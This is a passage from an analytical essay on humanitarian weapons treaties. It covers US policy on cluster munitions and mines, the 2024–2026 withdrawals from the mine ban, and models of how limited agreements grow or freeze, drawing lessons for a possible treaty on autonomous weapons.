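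An outside state may also lose its suppliers. Members cannot sell it the weapon, and banks in member states may refuse to lend to companies that make it. This pressure seemed to have worked in Israel, which announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped producing cluster munitions, but production has since resumed. The Pentagon's order was worth at least $210 million, and the Israeli government owns the manufacturer, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026). With state ownership and an order that large, the company is not very vulnerable to banks refusing to lend. Russia has apparently obtained cluster munitions from North Korea.

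Pressure on suppliers should work better where a deal passes through a member state. In August 2026 the US State Department notified Congress of a plan for Türkiye to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-designed cluster munitions. None of these three countries belongs to the treaty, but Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine buys 70 ATACMS missiles, other US weapons from Turkey* reports that one of the companies arranging the transfer, VTIC International, is from Bulgaria, which is a member. Bulgaria would extend the treaty's effect to a sale between non-members if it kept the company out of the deal; otherwise, even companies from member states could help supply the weapon.

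The remaining possibility is pressure from allies, since Article 21 obliges members to discourage non-members from using cluster munitions. Diplomats do much of this in private, so failures are easier to see than successes. The clearest failure came in 2023, when the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, although most of its NATO allies had joined the ban.

### American policy on cluster munitions

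The United States was a promising case for those who hoped the cluster munition ban would influence non-members. Congress banned exports of the weapons in December 2007 through a one-year budget law and made the export ban permanent in 2009, according to Common Dreams (2009). Later annual defence budgets have repeated the export ban.

It is hard to credit the treaty with the American export ban, because Congress acted five months before states adopted the treaty in May 2008. The Oslo process had already begun and may have influenced American legislators, but Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 could have prompted both the negotiations and the export ban. Israel had been a major recipient of American cluster munitions, which gave Congress its own reason to act.

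The Foreign Assistance Act lets a president bypass the transfer ban by declaring a transfer "vital" to US security and notifying Congress. Joe Biden did this for Ukraine, and made at least seven transfers between July 2023 and October 2024 without disclosing the quantities, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026). The restriction had lasted fourteen years before the US bypassed it for a partner it badly wanted to help in a major war.

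American policy has moved further from the treaty since then. Under the September 2025 contract, Israel will make the shells and transfer them to the United States over three years. Each shell holds nine submunitions, and each submunition holds about 1,200 tungsten fragments, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *HI Joins 36 Organizations to Urge the US to Stop the Purchase*. The treaty bans outright any munition with ten or more submunitions, so the shell falls just below that limit, perhaps by coincidence. But a permitted submunition must also detect and engage a single target, and one designed to spray fragments over an area presumably does not.

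In December 2025 the United States voted against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty, for the first time since the resolution was introduced in 2015. Russia cast the only other vote against, while 138 states voted in favour, including 25 non-members. Those 25 governments gave up nothing by voting yes, but the American vote is informative because it was a change from previous years.

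The proposed Turkish transfer would contain far more submunitions than the Israeli order. Human Rights Watch estimates the number at more than 10 million, nearly 6 per cent of the total that the treaty's members have destroyed. Most are in artillery shells that the US Army retired in 1994. The State Department said it was prepared to authorise the deal, although Congress could block it by resolution.

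### American policy on mines

American policy on mines has changed with the president. In June 2014 the Obama administration banned the production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines and said it was looking for a way to join the treaty, as Just Security reported at the time. It also gave up using the mines except on the Korean Peninsula. Donald Trump cancelled the limits on use in January 2020 because, according to the White House, they could put American troops at a severe disadvantage. Biden, who as a candidate had called Trump's decision "reckless", restored most of the limits in June 2022, according to The Columbian's *Most land mine use by U.S. military banned except for Korea*.

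Biden then undercut this policy in 2024 by sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which broke a 32-year export moratorium. Ukraine was a party to the mine ban, which prohibits acquiring the weapon, so the United States was helping a member break its obligations.

The second Trump administration has dropped the Biden limits. In a memo of 2 December 2025 from the Department of War (2025), as the Defense Department now calls itself, Pete Hegseth ordered a review and issued an interim policy to apply until he signed a new one. It has no geographic limits, and senior field commanders may authorise mines when they consider them necessary in a major contingency or "other exceptional circumstances". The armed forces may destroy stockpiled mines only if they are unsafe or no longer work.

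American forces still may not use mines that remain live indefinitely. Every mine must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up feature that deactivates it if this fails. Hegseth's memo does not mention the Mine Ban Treaty. It cites the CCW's amended mine protocol, which the United States has joined, and describes its own standards as stricter in some respects.

Changes in the military value of mines can hardly explain why American policy tightened in 2014, loosened in 2020, tightened in 2022 and loosened again in 2025. The wish to come closer to a treaty that most of the world had accepted is a plausible part of the explanation, but its influence depended on who was president. A member that wants to use mines has to give notice of withdrawal and wait, whereas the United States could change course with a memo that took effect immediately.

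### Bower's argument about norms without great powers

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower made the fullest case that such treaties can work without the strongest states. He studied the mine ban and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and argued that a treaty can set standards of acceptable conduct even when great powers reject it. Those powers then face expectations they did not choose, and they may limit their conduct or feel obliged to explain why they have not.

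Obama's mine policy is evidence that the landmine treaty influenced a country outside it. The United States had no legal duty to stop producing mines. On the last day of a conference of the treaty's members in Mozambique, it announced that it would stop, and presented the decision as a step towards joining. The timing and the language are hard to explain without the treaty.

Tracing what officials said and did over time can reveal motives that a count of destroyed weapons cannot. But officials like to give humanitarian reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, and a government with no plans to buy mines loses little by promising not to.

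Bower also wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the great powers had less to lose by restraint. In 2023 Russia, which had never joined the treaty, became the first country to vote against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution on the mine ban, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2024). By 2025 Hegseth was describing mines as "a necessary warfighting capability". He still argued that self-destructing mines reduce the risk to civilians, so the need to justify the weapon has not disappeared, though the justification required seems much weaker than in 2014.

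### Six withdrawals in a year

A member can leave either treaty by explaining its reasons and giving six months' notice, half what the CCW requires. If it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

No state left the cluster munition treaty in its first 14 years or the mine ban in its first 26. In July 2024, Lithuania passed a law to withdraw from the cluster munition treaty (Common Dreams, 2024). The following summer, five states gave notice that they would leave the mine ban, the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

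| State | Treaty left | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five governments cited the threat from Russia. Other members objected but could do little. After Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty, 47 countries formally condemned the decision, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. Lithuania did not reverse its decision, and within months it gave notice that it would leave the landmine treaty as well.

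Of the five states that decided Russia made the mine ban too dangerous, only Lithuania also belonged to the cluster munition treaty, and it left both. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the cluster munition treaty, so the fact that only one state has left it is weak evidence that it is more durable than the mine ban.

These withdrawals are the best evidence for the view that military value decides whether a ban holds. Members had come to think mines were worth more, though the treaty's text was the same. Norway is a partial exception, since it also borders Russia but has stayed in. However, its border is far shorter than Finland's, and because its government created the cluster munition treaty, quitting the landmine treaty would do more damage to its reputation.

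The withdrawals also show that the ban had been restraining these states. All five announced their intentions, accepted the criticism and waited six months. A government that thought the treaty meant nothing could have stayed in and bought mines quietly. The five also left without the mines they had destroyed as members. Poland regained the right to use mines, but it will have to pay for new ones. In December 2025 it announced plans to start making them again, deploy them along its eastern frontier and perhaps export some to Ukraine, Common Dreams reported.

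Membership of the mine ban has fallen only slightly, from 164 in 2024 to 162 now, because the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025 and Lebanon followed. But the number of members is a poor guide to participation here. Lebanon's accession matters because it is a mined country that has fought repeated wars with a neighbour outside the treaty. The Marshall Islands and Tonga cannot make up for the loss of Poland and Finland, which think they might have to fight a land war.

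### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the mine ban

Ukraine also announced its withdrawal, on 29 June 2025, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025), which cited military analysts who thought mines could help slow Russian advances. But because Ukraine was at war, its withdrawal would have taken effect only when the war ended and it needed mines least, so it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead.

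The landmine treaty has no provision for suspension. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) called Ukraine's attempt to suspend it unlawful for a state engaged in an international armed conflict. Switzerland's government decided on 15 October 2025 to object formally because it considered a suspension incompatible with international law, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*. The 2026 *Landmine Monitor* then found that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines. If the suspension is invalid, a member has broken the treaty's central rule during a war, which no member of the cluster munition treaty is known to have done.

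Russia never joined the mine ban and has laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine, so the ban restricted only one side. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of enemy reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies during war. A treaty that the likely enemy has not joined cannot create that fear, because the enemy has made no commitment that it could threaten to abandon.

The CCW avoids this problem by making its protocols binding only towards opponents that have agreed to apply them. The negotiators in Oslo rejected this condition because they wanted to eliminate the weapon, and a mine laid against a non-member is just as dangerous to the farmer who finds it later. As a result, the mine ban is most burdensome for members whose enemies have not joined.

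Other members now have two bad options. If they insist that Ukraine is still bound, they are saying that a country many of them are arming has committed a serious violation, and they have no obvious way to enforce the rule. If they accept the suspension, any member that goes to war can claim the same right, and the clause that keeps states bound until the fighting ends will no longer have any effect.

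## How a limited first agreement can grow

The mine ban would burden its members less if more states joined, so a government thinking of leaving a consensus body has good reason to ask whether a small agreement made outside it will grow. Most of the systematic evidence on this question comes from environmental and trade treaties, because researchers can compare hundreds of them, whereas there are too few humanitarian weapons bans for such comparisons.

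### Admitting the keenest states first

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, noticed that many international organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope to include. They argued that starting small can be a rational way to get a deeper agreement.

Their model lines states up by how much cooperation each wants. In an agreement on pollution of a shared sea, for example, state 1 wants the strictest limit and the last state wants the loosest. Members set a single limit for all of them, and changing it takes two-thirds of the votes. Each state votes for whichever option is closer to the limit it prefers.

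Two-thirds of 31 states is 21 votes. If the limit is the one state 5 prefers, states 6 to 31 all want a looser one, and these 26 states have enough votes to keep loosening it until it reaches state 11's preference, where only 20 states want to go further. Likewise, if the limit is the one state 25 prefers, 24 states want it stricter, and they can tighten it until it reaches state 21's preference, where again only 20 want to go further. Any limit between the preferences of states 11 and 21 is therefore stable, because no group of 21 states agrees on which way to move it. Negotiators could settle anywhere in this range, so the expected result is near the middle, at state 16.

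Suppose that every state gradually comes to want more cooperation, perhaps because the science improves or clean technology gets cheaper. At first the limit doesn't change, because it is still inside the stable range. Eventually even state 21 finds it too loose, and there are 21 votes for tightening it. Those states can tighten it only as far as state 21 wants, because without that state they are a vote short. From then on, the treaty becomes stricter only as fast as state 21, one of its less willing members, comes to want a tighter limit.

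A small founding group can avoid this. If the seven keenest states start alone, they need five votes to change anything, and the stable range runs only from state 3's preference to state 5's. As they admit others, the two-thirds rule protects the limit they set. If that limit is at state 4's preference, the group can grow to eleven members without giving those who want a looser limit enough votes to get one. It can grow much further if outsiders become more cooperative in the meantime.

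To illustrate the size of the difference, suppose state 1 wants each member to emit no more than 21 units of pollution, state 2 no more than 22, and so on up to 51 for state 31.

| | All 31 states join at the start | The seven keenest start |
|---|---|---|
| First limit (middle of the stable range) | 36 | 24 |
| Limit after every state comes to want 10 units less and all 31 are members | 31 | 24 |
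| Limit after every state comes to want 10 units more | 41, for 31 members | 33, for 7 members |

In the second row, both treaties have the same 31 members with the same preferences, and any limit from 21 to 31 would be stable. The treaty that began with everyone started with a looser limit and tightened it only to 31. The treaty that began small was already at 24, and the newcomers cannot gather the 21 votes needed to loosen it. Its founders might have tightened it further while they waited, but 31 members would not sustain a limit stricter than 21.

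Downs, Rocke and Barsoom tested their argument on the European Union and on twenty environmental agreements. The EU's history follows the sequence they predicted. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, recounts that the European Community began with six states partly because others were unwilling to integrate as far, and that cooperation later deepened while membership grew. But Gilligan also cites a rival explanation, in which each new member adds another contributor to a shared benefit. If that explanation is right, the EU would have deepened as it grew regardless of which states founded it.

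Twenty environmental agreements are a small sample for choosing between such explanations. Negotiators also don't pick the number of founders at random. States that already think alike may find it easy both to start as a small group and to deepen their agreement later, in which case the small start would not have caused the deepening.

The model also addresses participation and depth but not scope, the range of issues a regime covers. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, likewise excludes scope from its definition of a regime's width. The model therefore does not support the idea that a ban on one kind of autonomous weapon will lead to bans on others, though that idea may be right for other reasons.

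### If preferences move away from cooperation

The advantage of starting small depends on states coming to want more cooperation over time. We can also work out from the same model what happens if they come to want less, though this is an inference.

In the last row of the table, every state has come to want 10 units more. In the treaty with 31 members, the two-thirds rule now slows the loosening. The limit stays at 36 for the first five units of change, then rises in step with what state 11 wants, ending at 41. In the small treaty, the limit rises from 24 to 33, and no outsider wants to join.

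The small treaty still has the stricter limit, but it cuts pollution much less. Without any treaty, total pollution would be 1,426 units. The seven-member treaty reduces that to 1,416 and the 31-member treaty to 1,216, assuming that outsiders emit as much as they like and that members emit less than the limit if they want to. Founders who expect support to decline should therefore sign up as many states as they can while those states are still willing, even if the limit has to be weaker.

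The model assumes that members cannot leave, but real treaties allow withdrawal. The five states that left the mine ban in 2025 and 2026 had changed their minds about the weapon, and no voting rule could have kept them in. For weapons, a broad early membership would therefore give less protection than the model predicts.

It is hard to tell which way governments are moving on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly vote has barely changed since 2023, while armies have seen in Ukraine how useful such weapons might be. Advocates of a small first treaty tend to assume that reluctant states will change their minds, usually without defending this assumption enough.

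### Letting members promise different amounts

Gilligan's main objection is that the trade-off between breadth and depth depends on assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. If their policies can differ, a reluctant state need not weaken the others' commitments. That state wants to keep its own pollution high, but it gains nothing if its neighbours pollute more. The keen states can accept strict limits while the reluctant state accepts a looser one that is still below what it would otherwise emit, and all of them are better off.

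He built a bargaining model to show this. A state chosen at random proposes a list of members and a separate limit for each. If every invited state accepts, the treaty takes effect, and if any refuses, bargaining starts again with a new proposer. State *i* would emit an amount *z* if left alone and emits *x* under the treaty. Its welfare is

U*ᵢ* = −(x*ᵢ* − z*ᵢ*)² − Σ x*ⱼ*²

where the sum runs over all the other states. A state therefore loses when it has to depart from its own preferred level, and it loses when others pollute.

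In Gilligan's numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit if left alone and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. He compared a treaty among all five with one that leaves out the fifth.

| Emissions | Treaty among all five | Treaty among the four |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the other three keen states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| The reluctant state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

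Letting in the reluctant state makes three of the four keen states cut more. They benefit so much from the reluctant state's reduction from 2 to 1.34 that they will accept deeper cuts themselves to get it. The proposer uses its position to cut slightly less, but the total still falls by more than a third.

As Gilligan acknowledges, this assumes that a reluctant state joins only because its refusal would stop the whole treaty, at least for that round. Otherwise it would do better to stay out and benefit from the others' cuts while making none. When willing states leave a consensus body, they go ahead anyway, so the reluctant state can do this. The case for inviting everyone is therefore weakest in the situation that produced the mine and cluster munition bans.

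Those bans also come close to requiring the identical policy that Gilligan says causes the trade-off. Every member's permitted level is zero, so Finland could not have stayed in the mine ban by promising to lay half as many mines as Russia. Drafters can soften this a little by setting different deadlines or adding optional protocols like those of the CCW. A two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons would allow more flexibility, because the restrictions in its second tier could vary among members. But governments accept unequal limits on pollution more readily than unequal limits on weapons, because a state that accepts tighter limits than its rival may have to fight that rival.

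### Evidence from hundreds of treaties

If deeper treaties put states off, treaties with tougher provisions should have fewer members. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, using 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They recorded which provisions each one contained and counted how many states had ratified it by 2006, adjusting for how long it had been open.

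| Provision in the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant difference |
| Enforcement | No significant difference |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Assistance for all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |

Only the specific targets had the expected deterrent effect, and assistance could more than offset it. In an additional check, Bernauer and colleagues found that environmental treaties requiring unanimity for decisions did not attract significantly more members than those allowing majority votes. They therefore found no sign that the prospect of being outvoted keeps states out of such treaties.

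They acknowledge that their study has limits. They could observe only completed treaties, so depth may put states off earlier, when they decide what to negotiate about. Many enforcement provisions in environmental treaties may be nominal, and a state has no reason to fear a provision that nobody will use. Negotiators may also have added assistance because they already expected many poor countries to join, so I would not put much weight on the 648 per cent figure, though its direction is believable.

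In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov (2021) examine 234 trade agreements. They find a trade-off between the number of members and depth in first agreements among several states, but not in the same groups' follow-up agreements. They think members learn to cooperate through the first agreement. If so, having many members reduces depth at first, but the group's later agreements need not be shallow.

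Some theorists doubt that a deeper agreement is worth having fewer members. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which a coalition can start small and grow, but broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave everyone better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones. That result applies to public goods such as a stable climate, where every state's contribution counts. A weapons ban that changes what armies regard as acceptable might work differently, because a weak ban attaches little stigma to the weapon.

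### Trade restrictions and later growth

These studies mostly compare treaties at one moment. *Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic* (Morin, Laurens and colleagues, 2025) instead examines which of 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015 later gained amendments and new members.

They suspected that trade rules made the difference, for two reasons. A treaty that restricts trade in a harmful product helps firms that sell alternatives, which then lobby for stricter rules. It also hurts exporters in countries outside the treaty, who press their governments to join. When members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of fish caught by ships registered elsewhere, the affected fleets wanted their markets back, and countries including Belize, Honduras and Panama reformed their fishing practices and joined.

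The researchers coded 48 types of trade provision, 28 that restrict trade and 20 that make it freer. They then estimated how the number of provisions in a treaty related to its later amendments and accessions, controlling for the treaty's age and length. According to the study's conference manuscript, each additional restrictive provision was associated with about 23 per cent more amendments and 15 per cent more accessions. Provisions that made trade freer had no clear effect.

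These effects are modest in absolute terms. By the manuscript's estimates, a treaty of average age and length without any trade provisions would have about half an amendment and between six and seven accessions. One more restriction would add roughly a tenth of an amendment and one new member. Several restrictions would have a larger combined effect because the percentage increases compound.

Amendments can also weaken a treaty, so the researchers read a random sample of 183 amendments. About 90 per cent clearly or probably improved environmental protection or the institutions that support it, and 2 per cent appeared to reduce protection.

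The link between trade restrictions and amendments held up after controls for members' wealth, the treaty's subject and whether the United States or the EU was an original signatory. It appeared only in treaties with an explicit amendment procedure, so drafters have to include one if commercial pressure is to lead to changes in the text. The link with accessions was weaker. It shrank by more than half, and was only marginally significant, after a control for the number of original members. These findings are correlations. Negotiators who are serious about a problem may both restrict trade and keep returning to the treaty, and the study cannot fully rule out that explanation.

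Trade can also make an agreement less likely to grow. Böhmelt (2026) argues in *Dynamic environmental agreements and lower income countries* that poorer members often have reasons to want stronger commitments, but that dependence on trade can discourage them from seeking amendments.

### How the Montreal Protocol grew

The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is the usual example of a modest agreement that grew. In 1987 its negotiators agreed to freeze consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, at 1986 levels and later halve it. The amended text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) instead required industrialised members to cut consumption to a quarter of the 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, except for uses that members agreed were essential. It gave developing countries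 longer. Members also added other chemicals. In 2016 they added the hydrofluorocarbons that had replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate. Every country has ratified the protocol, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP, 2018).

The drafters of the Montreal Protocol included a procedure for tightening it. Article 6, as reprinted in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, requires members to assess the control measures at least every four years, beginning in 1990. Based on an assessment, they may lower the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. These changes are called adjustments, and members must receive any proposal for one at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

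Members must first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt it, provided that this includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. No national parliament has to ratify the adjustment, and it binds every member, including those that voted against it, normally six months after they receive formal notice.

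Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol is harder than tightening controls on one already listed. It requires an amendment under the parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it. A government that joined in 1987 could therefore be outvoted on how fast to phase out CFCs, but other members could not impose controls on a new chemical without that government's consent. A similar division in an AI agreement would let a majority tighten a technical threshold while leaving each state to decide whether to accept rules on a new subject.

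Many adjustments were small. In the 1995 *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, members lowered one figure in the limit on a group of CFC substitutes from 3.1 to 2.8, citing the assessments made under Article 6. Under the CCW's practice, a single objecting state could have blocked this change.

The protocol's third mechanism was a ban on importing the controlled substances from countries that had not joined. It was meant to stop those countries from gaining a competitive advantage and manufacturers from moving production to them. Morin and colleagues cite research that found the ban was enough incentive for several countries to join, but they also cite a statistical study that disputes this. Bernauer and colleagues put more emphasis on the fund that rich members paid into to help developing countries replace the chemicals. The ban and the fund affected the same countries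 over the same years, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

Some companies that had lobbied against the protocol also changed sides after developing profitable substitutes. By the early 1990s they were campaigning for a faster phase-out because it would enlarge their market.

States that negotiate a weapons treaty outside a consensus body can also include periodic review and adjustment by majority vote, because the reluctant states that would object are not taking part. Defence ministries may be warier than environment ministries of rules that others can tighten by vote, but an outvoted state could still withdraw.

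The Montreal Protocol's trade measure is harder to copy. A country that joined the protocol could sell to members again, but the mine and cluster munition bans prohibit transfers to anyone, so a manufacturer gains no customers when its government joins. To create the same incentive, members of an AI agreement would have to control something that outsiders wanted and could get by joining.

Supporters of small treaties among willing states should also be careful about citing the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. It came into force in 1989 with only 29 member states and the European Community, but Gilligan notes that they accounted for 82 per cent of world CFC consumption. The protocol began with a narrow scope and fairly modest obligations. The mine ban was also narrow, but it began with strict obligations and without the largest military powers. Montreal supports starting with a modest rule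 that includes the main users and is easy to tighten, whereas leaving a consensus body usually produces the opposite.

### Norm cascades and the tipping point

These accounts do little to explain why a government might change its view of what is acceptable. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assume that preferences change. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued that they change because states copy one another.

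"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change", a 1998 paper by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, divides the life of an international norm into three stages. At first, committed individuals and organisations try to persuade governments, and they usually succeed only where domestic pressure is strong. Once enough states have accepted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a "norm cascade" follows, in which governments adopt it even without much pressure at home because they want to be seen as respectable members of international society and to avoid being among the last to refuse. In the final stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

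Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of the world's states have adopted it. They gave the example of the mine ban, which about 60 states, close to a third of the total, supported by May 1997. Twice as many signed it that December. They added that it also matters which states adopt a norm, because some are critical, meaning the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. The decisions of Britain and France, which had both produced mines, counted for more than those of countries that had no mines.

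This account would explain how a small treaty can produce the change in preferences that the admission model depends on. If each new member makes the next one more willing to join, founders do not have to wait for better science or cheaper technology.

The landmine example is weaker evidence for a tipping point than it looks. Governments in 1997 were working towards a signing ceremony fixed for December, and many would have waited until then to commit themselves whether or not a tipping point had come in May. The one-third threshold is also a pattern observed in past cases, so campaigners can't use it to predict how many states will be enough next time.

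Later experience suggests that who the supporters are matters more than how many there are. Well over half of the world's states belong to the cluster munition ban, yet the United States has moved further away from it. About 130 states have spoken in favour of binding rules on autonomous weapons, twice the one-third threshold that Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, without changing Russia's position. Speaking in favour commits a state to less than joining a treaty does, so this does not refute Finnemore and Sikkink, but supporters cannot expect a cascade merely because they have passed the threshold.

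States could also imitate one another in leaving a treaty. The five states leaving the mine ban all gave notice within eight weeks of one another. Their shared fear of Russia may explain this without any copying, but each departure presumably made the next less embarrassing, just as each signature in 1997 had made refusing to sign more embarrassing.

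## How a limited first agreement can freeze

A limited agreement may also stay unchanged for decades because its members cannot amend it, because it reduces the pressure to go further, or because it makes whatever it leaves out look lawful. Each cause needs a different remedy. An easier amendment procedure, for example, will not help a treaty whose supporters have lost interest.

A treaty that stays narrow may have prevented a broader one, but only if states would have accepted the broader one then or soon afterwards. Otherwise nothing was lost, however weak the text looks later. Judging the cases below therefore depends on what alternatives were available at the time, and the evidence on that is often thin.

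### Incendiary weapons and a text nobody can change

In 1972 the UN General Assembly called incendiary weapons "a category of arms viewed with horror", according to UNODA's *Incendiary Weapons*. In Vietnam, American aircraft were then dropping napalm, a burning jelly that sticks to skin. In 1980, diplomats from 76 countries agreed on the CCW and its first three protocols. The Christian Science Monitor's *Firebombs part of new arms ban* called the result the first ban on conventional weapons in more than fifty years.

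The third of these protocols, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Incendiary Weapons* (1980), covers only weapons "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. For attacks on military targets inside inhabited towns, it also has a stricter rule for weapons dropped from the air than for all others.

| Weapon and target | Under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Napalm bomb dropped from an aircraft | Prohibited in all circumstances |
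| Incendiary rocket fired from the ground, with houses around the post | Prohibited |
| The same rocket, with the post clearly separated from the houses | Permitted if the army takes all feasible precautions |
| White phosphorus smoke shell | Not covered |

The distinction between air and ground made some sense in 1980, when air-dropped napalm was the main concern. Human Rights Watch's *Strengthening the Humanitarian Protections of Protocol III on Incendiary Weapons* (2011) notes that later complaints have mostly been about artillery and other ground-fired weapons.

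White phosphorus is the larger gap. It ignites on contact with air and gives off thick smoke, so armies use it to hide their troops. A typical artillery shell scatters 116 wedges, burning at about 815°C, up to 125 metres from the centre. The shell's designers meant it to make smoke, so it falls outside the definition even though it burns people. *Uncontrolled Burn* (Docherty, 2026) counts 23 verified cases in which Israeli forces used white phosphorus munitions in southern Lebanon in spring 2026.

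Several governments disliked the protocol's text from the start. Mexico, Egypt, Finland and Syria were among those that suggested using the CCW's review procedure to improve it. But the first review conference met only 15 years later and concentrated on landmines. The next two dealt with explosive remnants, anti-vehicle mines and cluster munitions. Amendments, like new protocols, need consensus, so any of the protocol's 117 parties can block a change.

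Objectors have since blocked even discussion of the protocol. In December 2021, Ireland proposed informal consultations on how states were applying it, but Russia and Cuba stopped them, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic (2022). In their *Working Paper on Incendiary Weapons* (2024), nine states tried again, asking only that the next president of the annual meeting consult informally and report back in a personal capacity. They wrote that consensus should protect vital national interests and not be used "to veto discussions in a multilateral forum". Russia blocked the proposal and kept any mention of incendiary weapons out of the meeting's report. At the November 2026 review conference, a small number of countries defeated another request for dedicated talks, according to Anadolu Agency's *Israel's use of white phosphorus in Gaza, Lebanon violates international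 law* (2026).

The amendment rule cannot fully explain the freeze, because CCW members tightened their protocol on mines in 1996 under the same rule. The rule blocks changes only while a state objects, and states that want more can negotiate elsewhere, as they did over mines. Few seem ready to do so over incendiary weapons. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Incendiary Weapons* (2025) lists 30 states that took a position on these weapons between 2021 and 2024. Most condemned them or wanted further discussion, and a smaller group called for stronger law. The clinic, which works with Human Rights Watch, wants states to take the matter to the General Assembly.

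A better text would not have prevented every recent attack either. In November 2024 a drone dropped two improvised incendiary weapons on ambulances parked at a cancer hospital in Kherson. Human Rights Watch verified a video of the attack, which first appeared on a channel linked to the Russian military. The stricter of the protocol's two rules already applied, because the weapons were delivered from the air and Russia is a party to the protocol.

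**What states might have accepted in 1980.** Thirteen states, including Austria, Egypt, Mexico and Sweden, proposed a total ban on use in 1979. Mexico's delegate said a majority supported one, but W. Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, later wrote that there had "appeared to be little support" for it at the preparatory conference. This disagreement matters less because a majority could not have adopted a ban under consensus.

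The main military powers were far from agreeing to a ban. The Soviet Union proposed protecting soldiers from incendiary weapons, but only those more than 50 to 80 kilometres from enemy lines, which would have excluded most of those fighting. An Indonesian proposal to forbid all incendiary attacks on targets in civilian population centres was more realistic. Germany and France have since put a similar rule in their military manuals, but there is no evidence that the United States or the Soviet Union would have accepted the Indonesian proposal in 1980.

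The protocol therefore probably did little harm when states adopted it. Any harm came later, because its existence made the CCW the natural place to discuss incendiary weapons, and Russia has a veto there.

### A ban on blinding lasers that held but did not spread

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has the same amendment rule and has also stayed unchanged, but this has done much less harm. It prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. UNODA cites it as a case where states banned a weapon before anyone had used it.

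The prohibition is narrower than its reputation suggests. It does not cover lasers that dazzle people temporarily, or blindness as a side effect of another lawful use of lasers. An army may use a laser to destroy a tank's sights, even if this blinds the gunner looking through them. Sweden and the Red Cross had wanted to prohibit deliberate blinding with any laser as a method of warfare. That would have covered a soldier who pointed an ordinary range-finder at somebody's face, and governments with thousands of range-finders in service did not want the legal risk.

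States therefore had a broader rule to consider, but those whose agreement mattered most would not accept it. Bruun writes that the CCW's outright bans mostly cover weapons in which states had shown no military interest, such as blinding lasers. This is slightly too strong, because there was modest interest in blinding lasers. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale, and the US Army was close to producing a rifle-mounted laser, which it cancelled the month states adopted the protocol.

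The ban has gone thirty-one years without an amendment, but this is not good evidence of lock-in, because the uses left out have not become a serious problem so far and nobody has made much effort to extend the ban. That could change as armies start to field high-energy lasers to shoot down drones, since such a beam could blind a person who happened to be looking towards it. If this began to happen often, states would have to argue about which cases were incidental, and a single party could again block an amendment to settle the question.

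### The Partial Test Ban and the loss of public pressure

A treaty can also freeze because it solves the part of a problem that people were angry about. By the early 1960s, fallout from open-air nuclear tests was turning up in milk and children's teeth, and protest movements in several countries wanted all testing to end.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests since 1958. Underground tests were the obstacle, because distant instruments could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and by early 1963 they had reduced their demand to seven visits a year. The Soviet Union offered two or three. In August 1963 the three governments settled for the Partial Test Ban, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

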